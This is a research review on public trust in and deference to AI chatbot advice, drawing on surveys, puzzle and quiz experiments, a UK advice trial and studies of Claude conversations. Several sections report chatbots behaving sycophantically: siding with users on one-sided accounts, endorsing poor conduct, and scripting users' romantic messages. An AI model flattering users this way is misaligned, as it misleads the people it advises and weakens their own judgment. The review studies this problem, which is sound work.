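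People who can check an answer don't need to trust its source, and 55% of people across the 47 countries said they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses. Many of them may be overconfident, since 61% of all respondents had no training in AI and 48% said they knew little about it. People who can check also don't always do so, and about two-thirds of employees who use AI at work admitted to relying on its output without evaluating it. Believing they could catch a mistake may do more to encourage people to use AI than to check its output.

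Differences in what surveys ask may also explain part of the gap between use and trust. A usage survey counts people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, while a trust survey may make people think of surveillance or job losses. Naming the technology made little difference in a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, where 44% were willing to trust generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots, and 45% were willing to trust AI in general. The purpose mattered more, with 52% willing to trust AI in healthcare. The kind of trust also mattered, as 65% believed that AI systems give accurate and reliable output but only 52% considered them safe, secure and ethical. The survey's measure of willingness to trust also combined relying on an AI system's output with giving it personal information, and someone could be willing to do one but not the other. To learn whether people trust AI advice, researchers need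 to specify the topic and ask about the advice itself, as Enock and Margetts did.

### Do people feel expected to ask?

People could come to expect each other to ask a chatbot before a big decision even if few of them trusted it much.

None of these surveys includes a question about whether people feel expected to consult AI in their private lives or think others should. This is the most needed measurement because three of the four tests for a norm depend on what people believe about others and how they treat those who deviate.

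The survey item closest to measuring this norm is in Pew Research Center's list of reasons for not using chatbots, "I think others will judge me for using them". Only 3% of non-users called this a major reason and 11% a minor one, while 85% said it was not a reason. Fear of disapproval therefore keeps few Americans away from chatbots. But the item doesn't measure blame for failing to use AI, which a norm of consulting it would involve. Pew also asked only non-users, so the result leaves out people who hide their chatbot use or who use one to avoid seeming careless.

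Other answers from non-users suggest that they are under little pressure to start using chatbots. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, and few expect to start within a year. If friends and relatives were urging them to try one, more might expect to do so. But these answers are weak evidence about everyone else. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, and many of their friends probably don't either. A social expectation to use chatbots would be more likely to appear first among people in their twenties and thirties, most of whom already use them.

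A better survey would start from a particular decision, such as whether to accept a job in another city. Researchers could ask respondents how many of their ten closest friends would consult a chatbot first, how many think a person in that position should, and whether they think so themselves. If most respondents didn't think so but believed their friends did, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance, in which most people misjudge what most others privately do or think. Researchers would then have to ask the same questions about following the chatbot's advice. Pew could start by reversing its existing question and asking chatbot users whether they think others would judge them for deciding without one.

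## When people see AI advice, do they follow it?

In experiments, people usually follow a chatbot's advice, even when it is wrong. In a test with reasoning puzzles, people who asked a chatbot adopted its answer about four times in five when that answer was wrong. In a British trial, three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. But recruiters, radiologists and judges seem to have made too little use of recommendations from pre-chatbot systems.

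### The dispute before chatbots

Psychologists used to disagree about whether people trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done or which American states had the most departing airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes more accurately, with about half the participants' average error in the airline task. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, which were their own in most of the studies. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though 83% of the people who saw both the model and the person forecast had seen the model do better. People lost confidence in the model after fairly small mistakes but rarely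 lost confidence in the human after larger ones.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. They measured weight on advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

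In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. "Weight on advice" is the fraction of the distance from the first guess to the advice that a person moves. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would score 0 by staying there, 0.5 by moving to 153, and 1 by adopting 163. People usually move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice, although they would generally be more accurate if they went halfway.

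Everyone in the experiment saw the same figure, but some read that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. The first group gave the advice an average weight of 0.30 and the second 0.45, so a person who started at 143 pounds would typically have ended at 149 in the first group and 152 in the second. Logg and her co-authors found similar gaps when people forecast the ranking of pop songs (0.21 and 0.37) and whom a stranger would find attractive (0.26 and 0.38). Researchers who tried to predict the result on attraction expected the opposite. Since only the label differed, the gap is close to a pure measure of deference.

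The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a person. People may start out favouring an algorithm and turn against it once they see it fail. They also favour it less when the alternative is their own estimate rather than a stranger's. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings divide about equally, and that a significant number move towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

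Gillespie and colleagues found that many people have already seen AI make mistakes, but this may not lead to widespread aversion to chatbots. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true outcome after every forecast, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to word an apology, or whether a mole looks harmless, may never find out that its answer was bad.

### Following wrong answers

It is hard to tell deference from good sense when the advice is right, so two recent sets of experiments used wrong advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. All participants could decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost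 every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with AI declined 6%. The model had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

When no money was at stake, people with access to AI answered more questions but got only 9% right, compared with 28% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, their average rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it, on a scale of 0 to 100. Among participants who could win or lose money, it rose from 38 to 74.

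Participants may have been reasonable to stop saying "I don't know", since they had little reason to suspect the AI and a guess based on a chatbot's answer is usually better than no guess. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got all but the hardest of these questions right. The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of deference. People without AI got 28% right, so some of those with AI must have abandoned an answer they knew or never tried to remember it.

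Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define "cognitive surrender" as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. This is narrower than deference, because someone can defer to an AI after checking its record carefully. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Hidden instructions made a chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

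In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on about half the puzzles. People without access solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when the chatbot's answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who opened it adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

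The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answers unaided. Someone who would have said "ten cents" anyway counts as having followed the chatbot. The drop in the share of puzzles solved, from 46% to 32%, is a better measure, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where people did open it. The results also don't show how carefully people thought. A participant could have read the explanation, checked it and still been mistaken, which would not be surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense.

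### Following personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the largest of these trials on everyday problems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a concern about health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal concern said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the comparison group.

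The chatbot gave the comparison group suggestions about hobbies, so the trial shows that people follow a chatbot's advice more often on personal problems than on hobbies. No group had a human adviser, so the trial does not show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend or a doctor.

The follow rates are also self-reported. Someone who already intended to walk more could truthfully report following a chatbot's advice to walk, even if the advice changed nothing. However, people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests they weren't only following advice that matched their plans.

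Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between how much was at stake and whether people followed the advice. They judged the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. More than 60% of people said they had followed even high-stakes advice. However, most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to leave a marriage.

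People who received personal advice ended up no better off than those who chatted about hobbies. Their well-being was slightly lower right after the conversation, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group, so people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that AI advice is useless. Reviewers found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter had stopped these from reaching anyone.

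### Professionals who follow too little

Studies of professionals, by contrast, have tended to find too little reliance on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites research on hiring from 2018, radiology from 2023 and pretrial courts from 2025, which suggests that people in these jobs make worse decisions because they under-use AI recommendations. The tools in these studies are an older type of AI that predicts an outcome, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. Unlike chatbots, they don't hold a conversation or argue for their conclusions.

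The usual explanation is that professionals overrate their own judgment. Logg and colleagues similarly found that national security experts who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which hurt the experts' accuracy. Reputation may also matter, since the freelance workers in Almog's experiment followed AI less when an evaluator could see them doing it.

These findings are consistent with the chatbot experiments. Radiologists have years of training and have usually formed their own opinion of a scan, while few people have an opinion about a cartoon turtle. In addition, "under-use" means following recommendations less than would be best, so a judge who accepts most of a tool's recommendations could still be under-using it.

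There is less evidence on how professionals respond to newer systems, and it is mixed. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study of endoscopy which reports that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it, so some professionals probably rely heavily on these tools. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. These patients said they were less likely to comply with medical advice, but their doctors did not treat other patients differently as a result. For a patient, following a chatbot may therefore mean deferring less to a doctor, so total deference need not rise.

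### What raises or lowers deference

Paying people for accuracy makes them defer a little less. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. Participants could therefore expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined to answer and the percentage they got right.

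| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined to answer** | | | | |
| AI on request | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| AI on request, frequent reminders of the money | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |
| **Answered correctly** | | | | |
| AI on request | 28 | 10 | 33 | 17 |
| AI on request, frequent reminders of the money | 28 | 11 | 27 | 16 |
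| AI answer shown automatically | 27 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

With money at stake, people who could consult the AI did so less often (4.9 questions out of six instead of 5.4 in the first of these experiments) and got more answers right. But they still did worse than people without AI and rarely admitted that they didn't know. Most of them probably still believed that the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, in which case it made sense to answer.

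Showing the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it. People can therefore defer to AI without asking it anything, for example when they read the AI summary above their search results.

Feedback may do more than money to help people judge AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned twenty cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among other participants. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers (92% instead of 88%), so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of money, but people who never learn that an answer was wrong have little chance to become selective.

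When Shaw and Nave gave participants only thirty seconds per puzzle, the participants solved fewer puzzles but were not reliably more likely to adopt the chatbot's wrong answers.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so surveys of trust are some guide to deference. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but in the second, scores made no clear difference to how often people followed the chatbot. In the British trial, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed its advice. This gives some support to Altman's impression of young people, although the differences may come from the problems people raised and the advice they received.

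Chatbots may gain influence as they learn about their users and as people get used to them. In the British trial, giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and reported being slightly more willing to take its advice as the days went by. Participants were at first less willing to take advice from personalised versions, perhaps because they found it intrusive that a new chatbot seemed to know them. Every group used a chatbot, so some of the rise in willingness may come from answering the same questions five times.

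Whether people follow AI advice also depends on how good the reasons for it are. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This suggests that people weigh at least some of what a chatbot tells them.

### Quizzes and life decisions

In a quiz, researchers can detect deference by checking whether people make mistakes after seeing wrong advice from an AI. Most life decisions have no known right answer, so mistakes can't reveal deference in the same way. If the nurse with the distant job offer accepts it because a chatbot recommended going, nobody can show that she chose wrongly, and she may be happier there.

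Unlike the quiz participants, she also has strong wishes of her own, weeks to think, a husband to talk to, and knowledge of her marriage that she may never have typed into a chatbot. These should make her less likely to defer. But she won't get the feedback that made people more selective in Shaw and Nave's experiment. If she moves and is unhappy, she will never find out whether she would have been unhappier at home. People in the 2015 studies turned against the statistical model because they saw it make mistakes, but she may never see that a chatbot gave her poor advice.

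Researchers could adapt weight on advice to a decision like hers by asking how inclined she is to go, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after she reads the advice. If she started at 30, read a recommendation to go and ended at 65, she would have moved halfway to 100. To find out how much of that shift was deference to AI, they could give the same text to other people facing similar decisions and tell some that a careers adviser wrote it.

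Many participants in the quizzes and the British trial followed the AI's advice even though no friends or colleagues expected them to use it or would ask why they had ignored it.

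## Do people hand decisions about their relationships to AI?

Some people let a chatbot manage their love lives, down to the wording and timing of each text message, but they appear to be a small minority. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting what users believed, valued or did. A more common problem may be that chatbots take the user's side, making people more certain of what they already thought.

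### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied users' conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to false beliefs, or to judgments or acts at odds with their own values. They call its three forms reality distortion potential, value judgment distortion potential and action distortion potential.

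A woman who asks Claude about her boyfriend could run into three problems. Claude might assure her that he is cheating when she has told it only that he replied late. It might call him selfish, and she might adopt that judgment instead of working out what she can accept. It might also write a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

The last of these is the closest to delegation. But Sharma and colleagues point out that deference is not disempowering in itself. If the message says what the sender would have wanted to say, she is not disempowered by their definition. They mostly measured the risk of harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next.

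A small Claude model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. The table gives examples, most of them from the larger model's instructions.

| Rating | Beliefs | Values | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The AI gives accurate information and admits what it can't know | The AI asks what matters to a user who is considering a break-up | The AI helps a user prepare for a hard talk with a partner, and the user picks the approach |
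| Mild | The AI lets a minor factual error pass | The AI tells a user, once, that it was wrong to stop replying to a date | A user asks, once, how to turn down an invitation |
| Moderate | The AI treats someone's glances as proof of love | A user keeps asking whether she was wrong in a row over her sister's wedding | A user asks whether to text someone, what to say and how long to wait |
| Severe | The AI supports a user's belief that her husband is poisoning her | Over 50 messages, a user seeks a verdict at every turn on leaving a partner who lied | The AI writes a user's dating profile and messages and scripts intimate conversations |

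To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for these risks and four for related conditions such as emotional attachment to the AI. The model gave the same rating as the person in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. But even a one-level error can move a conversation in or out of the 8%, which counts conversations rated moderate or severe. The model did worse on actions than on most of the other scales. In a separate check, the small model had discarded about 12% of the conversations in which the larger one found a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

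### How common the risks are

Each of the three risks was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common severe risk was to users' beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, leaving decisions and actions to Claude was the most common of the three, though still in under 1% of the sample. Sharma and colleagues counted 13,172 moderate or severe conversations for actions, 7,883 for values and 7,200 for beliefs.

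The risks were more common on personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe risk, compared with roughly 5% on health or on society and culture, and under 1% on software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rate. The 8% includes conversations that put only a user's beliefs at risk, so the share in which people handed over decisions about their relationships is probably lower.

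In conversations that posed a risk to users' actions, users had usually asked Claude what to do or say and accepted the answer. Claude seldom forced its guidance on anyone. Personal relationships were the most common subject of these conversations, ahead of careers and money.

### Scripted messages

These users most often wanted a complete script. In one group of severe cases, people asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to, 50 to 100 times or more in a single conversation. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and specified how long to wait before replying, such as three or four hours. People sent the messages with few or no changes.

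In another group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it at once and came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 1 in 5,500.

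The true number is probably higher, because few people who regret a text will return to the conversation to say so. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and a man whose girlfriend has just blocked him has a motive to blame whoever drafted the text. Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group of people who wrote alone or asked a friend for help, so their cases show that some people send chatbot-written messages they later disown, but not that these messages turn out worse than others.

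Scripting is also hard to notice, because a girlfriend who receives a scripted message usually can't tell that a chatbot wrote it. Even if half her friends had a chatbot write their messages, she might think the practice was rare, and people can't conform to a practice they don't know is common.

### Treating AI as an authority

Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that they expected to make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. The risks to beliefs, values and actions were generally more common when these conditions were stronger.

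Authority projection means that the user places the AI above themselves, for instance by writing "you know better than me". It is the closest thing in the transcripts to an open declaration of deference. Asking for advice repeatedly doesn't count, nor does telling Claude to act as an expert lawyer. Most users who projected authority treated Claude as an expert or mentor, with titles such as "Sensei". Others called it "Master" and asked permission to eat or sleep, though at least some of this was role-play.

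It was also rare, as the breakdown of moderate and severe cases covers only 539 conversations, about 1 in 2,800. Some of those don't belong there, because the user was playing the master and Claude the servant. Conversations in which people left actions or decisions to Claude were about 24 times as common, so most people who hand something over don't say that the AI's judgment is better than theirs. A shy man may delegate his texts to Claude because he dreads writing them, without deferring to its judgment.

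### A rise without a known cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe risks became more common in this sample, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People were rating more conversations about personal topics by the end of the period, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the risks also became more common within those topics.

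The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the models, because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping on release. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. Better models may also have given people fewer coding failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated and could raise the rate even if nobody's behaviour changed.

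In the chat histories donated for the research on oracle use, requests for a decision about a relationship did not rise significantly, and ghost-writing declined. These findings give little support to the idea that people increasingly delegate their relationships to AI.

The same ratings suggest that people like these conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users had visibly acted against their own values, which they often regretted. It did not fall below average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. The ratings don't prove that anyone preferred the risky replies, since users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative.

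Approval matters because AI companies use human preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot. Choosing the highest-scoring reply out of as many as 32 did not much change how common such answers were, so, at least on this test, ordinary training neither encouraged nor corrected them.

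### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance found that relationship questions make up a small part of Claude's use. It also measured sycophancy by having a Claude model judge whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude might agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help someone interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest.

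People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic sees this as one reason why Claude is more sycophantic about relationships. But if the same nine-point gap applies to relationship conversations, the extra pushback would raise their sycophancy rate by only about half a point, so it can't be the main reason unless pushback has a much stronger effect there. One-sided accounts are a more likely cause, since Claude can't ask the other person for their version.

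Sycophancy also makes deference harder to recognise. Suppose a woman wants to cut off her sister, and Claude suggests a conversation first. She argues until Claude agrees that her sister is toxic, and then stops speaking to her sister. She appears to have followed Claude's advice, but the judgment was hers from the start, and she now has the impression that an independent adviser shared it.

These rates describe the models people were using in March and April 2026. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations in which users push back, and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other topics too. Anthropic can't say how much of this improvement came from the new training data.

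### Effects on apologising

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such agreement affects people who have fallen out with someone. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are now old. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. These figures exclude replies that took no explicit side, which made up most of a typical model's replies.

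The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged that the poster behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either took their side or criticised them.

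People whose chatbot took their side in a real conflict felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. There, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

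Participants nevertheless judged the flattering chatbot's replies to be better, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair, even though it had only repeated their view.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, half the participants believed that a person had written the AI's reply. They trusted this supposed person more than the others trusted the AI, but the belief made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their judgment. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants in the imagined conflicts became surer of themselves because they had been told they were right, not because they were deferring to AI as such. AI could still make the problem worse, because chatbots give such approval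 more readily than people do, and at any hour.

The size of the harm is uncertain because the experiments compared an approving chatbot with a condemning one, not with one that gave ordinary balanced advice. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the article with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Hearing that may have made some people more apologetic than they would have been if left alone. The researchers had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

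### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Two of these researchers later made that comparison with a different team, in a test with 1,099 people reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). After one conversation about a conflict, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. The researchers did not measure willingness to apologise, so the test doesn't overturn the *Science* results, but it suggests that the critical chatbot produced part of the difference.

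Their main experiment lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 Americans. One group had no chatbot, and the others had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Members of the sycophantic group became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from their chatbot as from close friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), but spent no less time with other people.

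These effects are small, and the experiment may exaggerate them. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship, because flattery would matter most there. But the experiment may also understate the effects of long-term use, since it lasted three weeks and many people will use a chatbot for much longer.

In another of the team's studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. If people return to a chatbot because they feel understood, their repeated use is poor evidence that they defer to its judgment.

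### Rehearsing, or having nobody else to ask

In most of these conversations, people may be using a chatbot for a more benign reason, either to rehearse what they could say to someone or because no human adviser is available.

There is good evidence that people use Claude for rehearsal. About 92% of the conversations on relationships and lifestyle had no moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues instructed the model to classify practising a difficult conversation, or using Claude as a "thinking partner", as no risk. Rehearsal therefore can't explain the other 8%, except where the model misclassified a conversation.

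It is less clear that people turn to AI only when they lack other help. Some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Most of those seeking guidance mentioned no other source of support, but they may have had one. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whom they would have asked instead. In 3,850 conversations in which users depended heavily on Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that most users had some support from other people, though with gaps, and about a quarter had lost or rejected theirs.

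In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 participants each named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask about a problem, then discussed the problem with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version felt more strongly than those who used a neutral one that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand. The differences were modest, and the researchers did not check whether participants later talked to that person. But a chatbot could replace some talks with a friend even if the two people saw each other as often as before.

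Having nobody else to ask is a good reason to consult a chatbot, but it doesn't make a person less likely to defer to it. A friend who reads a message that Claude has written for someone may tell her it doesn't sound like her. Without such a friend, she has only her own judgment to weigh against the chatbot's, and she may trust her own less than usual if she is lonely or has just been through a break-up.

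## Do people accept AI verdicts on taste and morality?

Most people say they would rather get moral advice from a human, but AI advice changes their moral judgments about as much as human advice does. On taste, experiments done before ChatGPT's release found that people accepted a machine's recommendations for practical choices but wanted a human's for things they hoped to enjoy. It is hard to tell whether that preference for human recommendations has weakened, because the newer evidence is mostly about shopping, travel or advice in general.

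### Why these are hard cases

If the nurse asks a chatbot to check her pension sum, there is a right answer, and a good record on such sums gives her a reason to defer. But nobody can show her that the chatbot has been right before on questions like whether it is selfish to make her husband move. People also expect a moral view to be one's own. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that it would be odd to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Whether or not such deference is wrong, philosophers and participants in experiments tend to disapprove of it.

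Advice on taste is often a prediction. If a man asks ChatGPT which film he would enjoy tonight, he will know by the end of the film whether the answer was good. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, this kind of feedback made people more selective about which AI answers they accepted. People seldom get such feedback on moral verdicts. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments on pop songs and attraction also had to predict what other people liked, which may be why they trusted an algorithm on what looks like a matter of taste.

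People nevertheless ask chatbots for moral verdicts far more often than for help in reaching their own, as Cheng and colleagues found.

### Taste before chatbots

*Let the Machine Decide*, a summary by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann of their research from 2019, explains why people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective. People believe that machines share our capacity for logic but lack emotion and intuition, so they expect an algorithm to do badly at anything they would do by feel. The research consisted of four online lab studies with over 1,400 people and two online field studies with over 56,000. Castelo and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm for subjective tasks when its emotional abilities seemed more human. If that is right, people should resist today's chatbots less than they resisted earlier algorithms, because chatbots converse and express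 sympathy.

Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, described a similar pattern in shopping, which they called the word-of-machine effect. People preferred an AI recommender when they cared about a product's practical qualities and a human one when they cared about the pleasure it would give. Someone buying a winter coat might accept an AI's recommendation for the warmest one but want a person's for the best-looking one. The evidence came from ten experiments with over 3,000 people, according to the Darden School of Business, where Cian works.

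Two of the experiments help explain the effect. In one, people preferred a human even for a practical purpose when the recommendation had to match their unique preferences. They may have doubted both that a machine understood pleasure and that it could tell them apart from other customers. In the other, the effect disappeared when a human and an AI made the recommendation together. In *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020), an article about the same research, Longoni and Cian report that such a pair did as well as a human alone. The resistance also shrank when the researchers used a standard technique of asking people to consider why their first view might be wrong.

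### Has the resistance weakened?

People still say they prefer human advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, a 2025 paper, 283 people rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice), with 50 meaning no preference. The average was 63. People preferred AI advice only for technology and software (46), and their preference for human advice was strongest for dating and relationships.

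*AI recommendation vs. crowdsourced recommendation vs. travel expert recommendation* (2025) also found resistance, in an experiment on holidays. People saw an email advertisement in which a travel agency suggested a destination. They liked the advertisement best when a travel expert had picked the place and least when an AI had. The AI's choice struck them as unusual and slightly eerie, and it made them think more about what the agency stood to gain.

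Other results suggest that the resistance is weaker once people have an answer in front of them or have used a chatbot for a while. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to objective and subjective questions about economics did not systematically favour those written by humans. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment on relationship advice ended up more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. The gap was about twice as large for acquaintances as for friends or experts.

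This can be consistent with the finding that people most want a human adviser on relationships, because someone can be comfortable confiding in a chatbot and still prefer a person's advice. A woman may find it easier to tell a chatbot about a humiliating date, because it won't gossip, and still think her sister would give better advice. Akbulut's participants had also just spent five days talking to a chatbot, unlike the people who rated the ten topics.

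Shoppers seem to let chatbots influence what they buy. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites an article by the marketing-software company Semrush whose headline figure is that chatbots talked 57.5% of AI users out of buying. Even if that figure is accurate, it is weak evidence that people defer to chatbots on taste. A chatbot can put someone off a jacket by mentioning its price or poor stitching, without judging whether it suits him.

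People still prefer humans when researchers ask whose advice they want, but this preference is weaker in some studies of how they respond to advice. These studies asked different people different questions, so they cannot establish a trend. Repeating Longoni and Cian's experiments with a current chatbot would be a much better test of whether the preference has changed. The evidence is thinnest on taste outside shopping, such as whether people let a chatbot tell them which novels are good, how to decorate a home or what to think of a painting.

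### Feeds and advisers

Many people already let software choose their music and films, but this is different from asking it for advice. When a streaming service automatically plays another song, the listener may never learn why the service chose it, and she can enjoy, ignore or skip it without adopting anyone's judgment. If she asks a chatbot which album is the best introduction to jazz, she is asking for a verdict that she can defer to.

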